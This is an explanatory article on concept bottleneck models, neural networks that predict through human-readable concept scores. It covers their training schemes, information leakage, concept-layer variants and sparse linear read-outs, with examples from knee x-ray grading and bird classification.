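# Concept bottleneck models: predicting through human-readable concepts, from images to video

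## What is a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first scores a list of concepts, which are properties a person could name, and then computes its answer from those scores alone. Most work on these models concerns images, where the input is a photograph or a medical scan and the answer is a class or a grade.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades knee arthritis. A large network turns an x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into a long list of numbers, from which the model computes ten scores. Each score stands for a finding that radiologists look for, such as narrowing of the joint space on the inner side of the knee or bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone. A second, much smaller network uses only these ten scores to compute a severity grade from 0 to 3. If the grade is severe,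 a radiologist can check the scores and see, for example, a narrow joint space and a large spur. If she thinks the spur is an artefact of the image, she can lower its score and have the small network compute the grade again.

In symbols, the model is y = f(g(x)). The input x is a list of d numbers, here the pixel values. The function g turns them into k concept scores, and f turns these into the answer y. In the knee example, d is about 262,000 and k is 10. The layer that holds the k scores is called the concept layer, and f is called the read-out. Task accuracy measures how often the final answer is right, and concept accuracy measures how often the individual scores are right.

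The model's answer has to depend on the input only through the concepts. Suppose an engineer worries that ten findings leave something out and adds a side channel, a second path straight from the pixels to the grade. The side channel may carry its own estimate of the bone spur, so lowering the spur score changes only part of the spur's effect on the grade, even though the ten scores still look like an explanation. Koh and colleagues conclude that with a side channel, nobody can cleanly edit one concept on its own. If a model instead predicts the concepts and the grade side by side from shared features, editing its concept scores does not change the grade at all.

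A concept bottleneck model predicts the answer only from the concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, describes this as an assumption of conditional independence, meaning that given the concepts, the input holds no further information about the answer. The assumption is probably close to true for arthritis, because the concepts are the kind of findings doctors use to define the grade. When the list of concepts is less complete, either the model loses accuracy or the missing information gets into the concept scores, a problem researchers call leakage.

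Each concept also needs its own unit, which is the position in the layer that holds its score. A concept bottleneck model is trained so that each unit predicts one named concept. Without that training, the numbers in the middle of the network could mix narrowing, spurs and film exposure in any proportion, and no one could read or edit them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit that predicts its concept may also carry other information about the image. In the worst case, it could encode the entire input and still predict its concept.

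### From pixels to scores

The first part of g is the backbone, a network that turns an image into a feature vector, which is a list of unnamed numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that summarises the image for the layers that follow. Researchers rarely train a backbone from scratch. Koh and colleagues started with two networks already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, ResNet-18 for the knees and Inception-v3 for a second task with birds, and adjusted them to the new images.

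A linear layer follows the backbone. It computes each output as a weighted sum, multiplying every input by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. The result can be any number, positive or negative. If the next step converts it into a probability, it is called a logit.

For concepts that are either present or absent, the usual conversion is the sigmoid, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), which maps a logit ℓ to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Each concept gets its own probability because a bird can have a black wing and a striped chest at once. Only one class can be correct, so class logits are converted with softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Three species with logits of 2, 1 and 0 receive probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

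In most of these models, the read-out is one linear layer. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts and 200 species, so its read-out has 22,400 weights, each linking a named attribute to a named species. The knee model instead uses a small three-layer network.

### Attributes, and how deep networks overtook them

Researchers used this idea before it had a name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for attributes such as "bald", "rosy cheeks" and "eyeglasses". To decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a final classifier compared the attribute scores of the two faces. This gave 83.62% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public benchmark of 13,233 pictures, better than any earlier method. Some features of a face are hard to put into words, so they added "similes", scores for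 how closely a mouth or a nose resembles that of a particular reference person. This raised accuracy to 85.29%, compared with 99.20% for human judges. The final classifier also received six numbers about head pose and image quality, so it did not rely only on attributes and similes. Online workers took a month to label the attributes. Three of them had to agree on each label, and more than 125,000 agreed labels cost less than $5,000.

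In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used an "attribute layer" to recognise kinds of animal for which their system had no training pictures. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and used a table from earlier psychological research of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. If the system has learned to detect stripes and hooves from other animals, it can recognise a zebra using only the zebra's row in the table. For each attribute in the row, the method divides the probability that the image shows the listed value by how common that value is, then multiplies the results together.

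Later methods outperformed both approaches. Taigman et al. (2014), in *DeepFace*, trained a deep network on four million face images and reached 97.35% accuracy on the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues had used, reducing the previous best method's error by more than 27%. Some of that gain must have come from the amount of data. Methods that learn directly how well an image fits a class description also did better on unseen classes than predicting attributes first. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a broad comparison of such methods, included the older technique mainly for its historical importance. Many researchers concluded that using named attributes reduced accuracy.

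Koh and colleagues revisited the design in 2020, gave it its present name, and showed how to convert almost any black-box model into a concept bottleneck model. A black-box model here is a network trained to predict the answer directly from the input. Their method resizes one layer to have k units and adds a term to the training objective that pulls each unit towards its concept. The resulting models performed almost as well as the black-box model on the bird task and slightly better on the knee task.

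### The knees and the birds

The two datasets in that paper appear throughout the later literature, especially the bird dataset, and their differences affect how to interpret results on them.

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each data point being one knee at one visit, and never split a patient's images between training and test. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity on x-rays, which normally runs from 0 to 4. Radiologists had recorded most of the other findings only for people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. The dataset counts those findings as absent for everyone else, so the concepts cannot separate most knees at grade 0 from those at grade 1, and the researchers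 merged the two grades, leaving four levels. They also dropped eight of the 18 recorded findings, which were absent in at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten are joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer side, and bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) at four places each. Two radiologists read each image for the overall grade and for narrowing, but only one read it for spurs and sclerosis, so the labels for those concepts reflect one person's judgement.

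The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, a single online worker who was not a bird expert labelled 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Workers sometimes disagreed, for example over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues made the labels consistent by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that applied to at least ten species.

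After that vote, every photograph of a species carries the same 112 labels, even if the beak is out of view or the bird is a female or juvenile with different plumage. A network could therefore get the attributes right by identifying the species first and then inferring its attributes, which reverses the intended order. High concept accuracy on CUB is thus weaker evidence than it looks that a network detects the attributes in the image. The knee data have less of this problem, since two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

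### Explaining a finished model instead

The main alternative is to leave the black-box model as it is and look for concepts in it afterwards. A common way is to fit a linear probe, which is a linear layer trained to predict whether a concept is present in an image from the trained network's internal activations. Concept activation vectors, a well-known method of this kind, treat the concept as a direction among the activations and measure how sensitive the network's prediction is to movement along it. These methods don't change how the network is trained, which is an advantage when the network already exists.

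Probing works less well when the network never learned the concept in a form that a probe can find. Koh and colleagues compared probes on their black-box models with the concept layers of their bottleneck models. On the knee X-rays, the best probe had an average error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models, on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. On the bird images, the probe got 9% of the attributes wrong and the concept layer 3%. Even an accurate probe can establish only that the network contains information about the joint space. The grade may not depend on that information, and there is no obvious way to change the activations so that only the information about the joint space changes.

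A concept bottleneck model is meant to close that gap. The read-out computes the answer only from the concept scores, so a person can read the reasons for a prediction and correct any score that is wrong. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that misses a bird's striped chest and names the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the model names the right one. An engineer debugging the model can also check whether a mistake began in the concept scores or in the read-out.

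The concepts explain the model's output, but they need not cause the outcome it predicts. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting the swelling score can still improve the prediction. In experiments with 705 participants, Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models improved people's decisions only when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and the users actively worked with them.

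### Scoring a phrase against a picture

The drawback, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, later provided a way to avoid this labeling. The most important one here is CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

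CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a phrase into a vector with the same number of entries. According to *Generative Models* (2026), training takes a batch of N captioned images, compares every image with every caption, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the mismatched pairs score low. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

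To classify an image, a user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a sparrow" and computes the cosine for each phrase. The model multiplies the cosines by 100 to get logits, following the formula in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), and applies softmax to get probabilities. Multiplying by 100 turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. For example, if the sparrow phrase has a cosine of 0.30 and a finch phrase has 0.25, the logits are 30 and 25, and the sparrow gets a probability above 99%.

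A concept bottleneck model can use the same comparison to score concepts before it predicts a class. If the text is "a bird with a striped chest" instead of a class name, the cosine is a score for that concept, and nobody has to label striped chests. In effect, the phrase's vector supplies the weights of a linear layer on top of the image's features. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models that match text with images removed the need to label concepts image by image, and CLIP has become the most common backbone. The survey by Knab and colleagues covers two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

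However, the cosine measures how well a phrase fits a picture, not the probability that the chest is striped. CLIP learned which caption belongs to which picture, so a phrase about a striped chest may get a high cosine simply because the bird is a sparrow.

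## How is the concept layer trained?

Koh and colleagues turn a black-box model into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept's label. Their black-box comparison models have the same architecture but not the penalty, so the units get their meaning from the penalty, not from the layer's size.

The penalty is a loss function, a formula that measures how far a prediction is from the correct value. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. The knee findings are graded, so the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded grades. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which equals −log(p) if the concept is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent, where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.88 for "striped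 chest" gives a loss of 0.13 if the chest is striped and 2.12 if it is not.

On average, bird attributes are absent about nine times as often as they are present. A network could therefore keep its loss low by nearly always predicting "absent". To prevent this, Koh and colleagues gave the rarer "present" labels more weight. The model needs concept labels only during training.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

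The engineer can fit the concept predictor g and the read-out f separately or together. Let L_C be the loss for one concept and L_Y the loss for the final answer. Training image i has pixels x_i, true concepts c_i and true answer y_i, and g_j is the score for concept j. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes.

Independent training fits each part to the true labels:

g minimises Σ_i Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij)

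f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)

In the knee example, f learns which grade goes with the findings radiologists recorded. But in use, f receives g's estimates, which contain errors that were not in f's training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, and as the drawback of keeping the read-out closest to what the concepts mean to people.

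Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f to its predictions:

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)

This lets f adapt to g's mistakes. If g measures the joint space well but often misses hardened bone, a sequentially trained f can rely more on the joint space. Independent training doesn't teach f to make this adjustment, because every finding in its training data is correct. The arthritis grades still have no influence on g.

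Joint training fits both parts at once, using a weighted sum:

f and g minimise Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij) ]

Now errors in the grade also change g. If a slightly different version of "narrow joint space" predicts the grade better than the radiologists' version, g can drift towards it. This can improve the predictions, as it did on the birds, but it can also lead the network to encode information in the scores beyond the named concepts.

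Joint training is common in recent work, though its advantage can be small. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tried all three schemes on MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. Joint training performed about as well as independent training and was slightly better at detecting defective images.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) connects the schemes by adding to the joint loss a second task loss, computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. As the weight on this term grows without limit, f in effect learns from true concepts alone, which is independent training.

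That extra term can give units some meaning without any concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary bird classifier and overwrote them with the true values of 22 concepts when computing the term. After training, the units' own values predicted the concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%. This is the chance that a unit's value is higher for a random image with the concept than for a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. An independently trained model with the usual concept loss reached 93.9%.

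### Choosing λ

The weight λ sets how much the concept labels count in joint training. As λ goes to zero, the concept loss disappears and the model becomes a black box with a narrow layer. As λ goes to infinity, g fits only the concepts and f learns to predict the target from g's output, which amounts to sequential training.

Koh and colleagues chose the weight on each concept's loss that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high on held-out images. This was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The difference is smaller in practice because the formula adds up the losses of all the concepts. The ten knee findings have a combined weight of 10, and the 112 bird attributes have a combined weight of 1.12. With a weight of 0.01 on the knees, the units matched the findings so poorly that replacing their scores with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less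 accurate.

The same value of λ may mean different things in different papers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) multiplies the task loss by λ and the concept loss by 1 − λ, so a larger λ puts less emphasis on the concepts. The balance also depends on the sizes of the two losses, which change during training. To account for this, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) continually rescales the concept loss to the recent average size of the task loss, so that λ = 1 keeps the two roughly equal. It also adds a loss to reduce leakage and phases it in gradually, so that it does not interfere while the units are first learning their concepts.

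### Logits or probabilities

For a yes-or-no concept, the concept layer can pass either the logit or the probability to the read-out. Koh and colleagues passed logits in their sequential and joint bird models. When they trained another joint model with the same λ but passed probabilities, its task error was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the joint model that passed logits.

They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder, which is plausible. Training sends an error signal backwards through the network, and the sigmoid multiplies that signal by its own slope, σ(ℓ)(1 − σ(ℓ)). The slope is never more than 0.25, and at a logit of 5 it is below 0.007. So when a unit's logit is far from zero, an error in the predicted species barely changes that unit.

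Logits can also carry more information beyond the concept itself. Logits of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, which are nearly equal inputs to a linear read-out. The second logit is twice the first, however, and the network could use that difference to tell two species apart. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from leakage, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Logits are also awkward to correct by hand, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit and the user has to pick a large number instead.

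The concept loss does little to stop the network from storing extra information in a unit's exact value, since the loss is close to zero for both 4 and 8 when the concept is present. Almudévar and colleagues add a loss term that pulls a unit towards 3 when its concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. They also add random noise to the units during training. Any difference in a unit's value between two birds with striped chests then raises the loss, so training discourages it.

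### How accurate are the concept scores?

In Koh and colleagues' bird models, the concept layer got 3.4% of the attributes wrong with independent or sequential training, which fit g in the same way, and 3.1% with joint training. In their knee models, the concept layer's root-mean-square error was 0.53 with independent or sequential training and 0.54 with joint training. At the chosen values of λ, joint training did almost no harm to concept accuracy, even though it lets the final answer influence g.

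The linear probes described earlier are trained on the same concept labels, but their training does not change the underlying network. A probe's accuracy therefore indicates how much of each concept a weighted sum can recover from a network trained only to predict the answer. The probes did not match the concept layer's accuracy, which is a reason to train a concept layer.

The probes predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did. On the knee data, Koh and colleagues fitted probes at many depths of the network. The best probe had an error of 0.68, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' findings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. On the bird data, the probe's error was 9%, but error is a weak measure because always answering "absent" would also be right most of the time. The F1 score is more informative because it combines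 the share of "present" answers that are correct with the share of present attributes that the model finds. It was 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the concept layer.

The knee result is stronger evidence than the bird result. The researchers probed only one layer of the bird network, and an earlier layer may have held more information about the concepts. A concept layer can also score well on the bird labels just by recognising the species. On the knees, the researchers also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own units under constraints meant to make them interpretable. The error was again 0.68. These general constraints did not lead the network to learn the radiologists' findings, whereas training on the radiologists' labels did.

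### Hard concepts

Logits and probabilities are both "soft" scores, which can take any value in a range, whereas a "hard" concept layer passes on only 0 or 1 for each concept. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the model rounds each probability to 0 or 1. Ten hard concepts allow 1,024 combinations, and any two images with the same combination get the same answer.

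Rounding the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 is meant to keep other information out of the concept layer. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that training the read-out on probabilities improves the answers but corrupts the concept predictions. Rounding makes g harder to train, however, because a small change in the logit usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so no error signal gets back to g. Independent training avoids this problem because f learns from the true concept values, which are already 0 or 1. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training reduces performance because f and g cannot adjust to each other.

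A later solution makes joint training possible. For each concept, the model randomly draws a 0 or 1, using the predicted probability as the chance of a 1, and passes the result to the read-out. During backpropagation, the training procedure treats the draw as if it were a smooth function of the logit. The model repeats the draws several times and averages the resulting predictions.

### Concepts as vectors

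Other researchers gave each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent a concept by a vector of m numbers instead of a single score. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function, shared by all the concepts, turns the pair into a probability p. The concept layer then passes on the mixture

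v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

If p is 0.1 and a user knows the concept is present, she sets p to 1 and the read-out receives only v⁺. To prepare the model for such corrections, the researchers randomly replaced each p with its true value a quarter of the time during training. They trained the model jointly on a weighted sum of the task and concept losses.

With k concepts, the layer now has k × m units. One bird experiment used m = 16. At that size, 112 concepts would need 1,792 units, and a linear read-out for 200 species would have 358,400 weights instead of 22,400. People can still read the probabilities, but the read-out uses the vectors, so no single weight links "striped chest" to a species any more.

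The vectors also hold information beyond the concept itself. When the researchers plotted the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two clear clusters, and birds of the same species lay close together within each cluster. The researchers also trained a model on a random quarter of the bird attributes, then used a simple linear classifier to predict the other three quarters from its concept layer. The classifier got 94.3% of them right, compared with 91.8% for a rival design that adds unlabelled units beside ordinary concept scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the vectors are more interpretable, but it is at least as good a sign that they carry information about attributes that nobody assigned to them.

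### Concepts that depend on each other

All the layers so far use the image to score each concept separately. But real concepts tend to go together. For example, a bird whose main colour is yellow probably has a yellow crown. Havasi and colleagues modelled this by predicting hard concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it. Their method takes about 15 times as long as an ordinary hard model to process the bird test set.

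Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the chain by predicting a joint normal distribution over all the logits. For each image, the network outputs a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each pair of logits varies together. The model draws sets of logits from this distribution, samples a zero or one for each concept with the probability its logit gives, and averages the read-out's predictions over the draws. This takes no longer than an ordinary hard model. But for 112 concepts the matrix has 6,328 distinct entries, and that count grows with the square of the number of concepts.

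The training loss combines the concept and task terms used in joint training with a third term that discourages unnecessary links between concepts by penalising the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. An off-diagonal entry is zero when its two concepts have no remaining connection once the others are known.

The matrix matters most when a user corrects a concept, because the correction also shifts the other concepts' logits. After a single correction, each other logit shifts by the change in the corrected logit, multiplied by the covariance of the two logits and divided by the corrected logit's variance. Suppose the logits for "yellow main colour" and "yellow crown" each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a user raises the first logit from −1 to 2, the second rises by 2.4, from −0.5 to 1.9, and the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.38 to 0.87.

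Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested a version with one fixed matrix for the whole dataset. People can inspect that matrix to see which concepts go together, but this version was slightly less accurate on the birds than the one with a separate matrix for each image. Before any corrections, modelling the links between concepts made little difference to the concept scores. Concept accuracy on the birds was between 95.0% and 95.3% for every type of layer they compared.

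A stochastic layer can be added to a model that has already been trained. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues freeze a trained concept bottleneck model, use its logits as the means and train only a small module that supplies the covariances. They tested the method only on the bird dataset, where training took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a full stochastic model. Concept accuracy stayed at 94.9%. Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which could matter if a regulator has already approved that model. Including corrections in the training made the module respond better to them but raised the training time to almost four hours. Their own full stochastic model did worse than an ordinary hard model, unlike in the 2024 paper, so the post-hoc method's advantage over full training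 may be partly due to a weak baseline.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds 20 unnamed units to the stochastic layer. These units share a normal distribution with the named concepts, so correcting a named concept can also shift the unnamed units. In the paper's experiments, the choice of layer mattered a lot when the concept list was short. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the researchers kept only nine of the 85 attributes. The hard, stochastic and vector layers all predicted the nine concepts almost perfectly, with ROC-AUCs of 99.1% to 99.3%. But the hard and stochastic models identified the animal correctly 68% of the time, compared with 92% for the vector model and the new design. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine attributes reached only 76%, so the two more accurate models must have used information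 that the nine concepts do not contain.

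## How does the sparse linear read-out turn concepts into an answer?

A linear read-out gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant called the bias. For class i, with concept scores c_1 to c_k, weights W_ij and bias b_i, the class score is

s_i = Σ_j W_ij c_j + b_i

Softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities. The product W_ij c_j is the contribution of concept j to class i. A class score is the sum of its contributions and its bias, so a full list of these terms accounts for the score exactly.

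Suppose a model has three concepts and two classes, and an image gets the concept scores 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5.

| | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept 2 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Concept 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 | | 0 |
| Class score | | | 1.5 | | −0.6 |

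Softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.89. If a user sets concept 1 to zero, A's score falls from 1.5 to −0.1 while B's stays at −0.6, so A's probability drops to about 0.62.

A concept can affect a class's probability even if its weight for that class is zero. Concept 2 has no weight for A, but it lowers B's score by 0.9. Setting concept 2 to zero raises B's score to 0.3 and lowers A's probability to 0.77. A list of A's contributions would omit this effect, so explaining why A beat B requires subtracting B's contributions from A's. Of the 2.1 gap between their scores, concept 1 adds 1.6, concept 2 adds 0.9, concept 3 subtracts 0.5, and the bias adds 0.1.

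The negative score in the example is normal. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) rescale each concept's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images, so a score of 0 means that the concept fits the image about as well as it fits the average image, not that the concept is absent. One of their models classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. It misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting that score to 0 changed the answer to "strainer".

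### Why most weights should be zero

A person can easily check three contributions to a class score, but a dense read-out would produce many more because it gives every concept a weight for every class. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, so each class score would have 4,505 contributions, and the read-out would have about 4.5 million weights in all.

A user who sees only the largest contributions may learn little about a decision, because the small ones can add up to much more. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, examined how an earlier model, LaBo, classified a photograph of a bird. Its five largest contributions were 0.02 each, and all the others together came to 41.25. They also tested several models after keeping only the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed LaBo's answer on 81% of the images, and the answer of LM4CV, which has a dense read-out, on 98%.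 Even the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, which already had most of its weights at zero, changed 49% of its answers.

A sparse read-out avoids the problem because most of its weights are zero, so few contributions can go unseen. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, showed how to train one for a large network. They worked with ordinary black-box models, so their read-out used unnamed features instead of concepts. In an ImageNet network, they cut the number of features used per class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30 with little loss of accuracy. Keeping only the ten largest weights per class lowered the sparse read-out's accuracy from 72.2% to 69.8%, and the dense read-out's from 74.0% to 58.5%. The dense read-out still reached 55.2% without its ten largest weights per class, so the features that looked most important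 were largely replaceable.

Sparsity also helped people predict what the model would do. Wong and colleagues showed online workers computer-generated pictures of five randomly chosen features that the model used for a class, along with the features' weights. Without knowing the class, the workers had to pick which of three photographs the model would score highest for it. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse read-out and 36% for the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. Five features are a larger share of a sparse explanation than of a dense one, which is probably much of the reason for the difference and is also the practical argument for sparsity.

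### The elastic net

To get a sparse read-out, Wong and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. If ĉ_n is the list of concept scores for training image n, and y_n is its class, training minimises

(1/N) Σ_n L_Y(W ĉ_n + b, y_n) + λ R_α(W)

R_α(W) = (1 − α) · ½ Σ W_ij² + α Σ |W_ij|

This λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ of joint training. The penalty R_α, known as the elastic net, mixes an L1 term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, with a squared L2 term, the sum of their squares. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty does not apply to the biases.

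Only the L1 term produces exact zeros. A penalty pulls a weight toward zero with a strength equal to the penalty's slope. The slope of ½W² is W, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks, and the weight never quite reaches zero. The slope of |W| stays at 1 however small the weight is. A concept therefore keeps a weight of zero unless moving away from zero would reduce the prediction loss by more than λα per unit of weight.

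The training algorithm applies this rule after each ordinary training step. It moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if the weight would otherwise cross it. If the amount is 0.05, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25, −0.30 becomes −0.25, and 0.03 becomes 0. The algorithm then divides each result by a number slightly above 1 to account for the squared term.

The λ that will give a useful number of concepts isn't known in advance, so the algorithm computes a series of read-outs, called the regularisation path. It starts with the smallest λ that keeps every weight at zero, which leaves the model with only its biases and the same answer for every image. It then lowers λ to a thousandth of that value in 100 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, which are usually close to the new solution. As λ falls, more concepts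 get non-zero weights, and the order in which they appear roughly ranks their usefulness.

Someone then has to choose a read-out from the path. Wong and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images, measured every read-out's accuracy on them, and took the sparsest one within 5% of the best. They call this threshold illustrative. The method came into wider use in large part because it is fast. For one task with 50,000 images, standard software took nearly 13 hours to compute the path on an ordinary processor, while their solver took 33 minutes on a graphics card. The full ImageNet path took about six hours.

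Oikarinen and colleagues applied the same solver to named concepts. They set α to 0.99, so the penalty was almost entirely L1, and chose λ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. In the ImageNet model, 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights were non-zero. That is few enough to draw a diagram of what separates two similar classes. For example, "citrus fruit" links strongly to both orange and lemon, while the orange-coloured concepts link to orange, and the yellow ones and limes link to lemon.

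The weights are also few enough to edit by hand. When the model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, the researchers raised the weight from "a green color" to grasshopper and lowered its weight to cricket by the same amount. Five such edits, which changed ten weights in total, corrected 38 predictions and introduced 17 errors, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The researchers appear to have measured this on the same images they used to choose the edits, so the true gain may be even smaller. Still, it is unusual to be able to trace an error in a large network to a single weight and measure the effect of changing it.

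### Counting the concepts behind each class

Thirty weights per class may be sparse for a computer but are still a lot for a reader, and papers differ in how many they allow. Srivastava and colleagues proposed a common measure, the number of effective concepts, or NEC. For a model with C classes and k concepts,

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1[W_ij ≠ 0]

where the bracket counts 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, each class has two non-zero weights, so the NEC is 2. To reach a chosen NEC, they compute a regularisation path, take the read-out with the nearest value, and delete its smallest weights until the count is exact. They recommend an NEC of 5 because a person can inspect five concepts without much effort.

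The main reason to compare models at equal NEC is that accuracy alone can't distinguish good concepts from meaningless ones. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a layer of k "concepts" whose weights are random numbers. Suppose the backbone gives d features with covariance matrix Σ, and some linear classifier uses those features directly, with weights w. A linear read-out on the random concepts can imitate that classifier with an expected squared error of at most

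λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which measures how widely the features vary. The bound shrinks as the model gets more concepts. Once there are as many concepts as features, the read-out can recover the original features from the concept scores, and the names of the concepts make no difference.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same weakness in terms of the model's structure. If the concept scores are W_c z, where z is the feature vector, the read-out computes W W_c z. The product W W_c is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the features. In their experiments, such models reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. When they added a simple non-linear step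 inside the concept predictor, accuracy with irrelevant concepts dropped by about 25 percentage points.

Limiting the number of weights narrows this loophole, because a read-out with five weights per class can't reproduce every linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Srivastava and colleagues found that random concepts came close to the best possible accuracy at a large NEC. At an NEC of 5, random concepts reached only 68%, while the researchers' own model reached 89%. A model with 300 concepts per class may therefore beat one with five simply because it can use more information that isn't covered by the concept names.

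Equal sparsity does not guarantee meaningful concepts, however. On the bird dataset, with a backbone already trained to tell the species apart, random concepts reached 69% at an NEC of 5, while the label-free model reached only 54%. Presumably that backbone's features separate the species so well that a few random mixtures of them are enough. NEC makes comparisons between models fairer, but somebody still has to check the concepts.

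NEC is also an average over classes, so some classes in a model with an NEC of 5 use more than five concepts. It counts a tiny weight the same as a large one. And since the weights are the same for every image, NEC can't distinguish a prediction that rests on one strong contribution from one that rests on five moderate ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends NEC with the number of contributing concepts, which measures sparsity for each decision.

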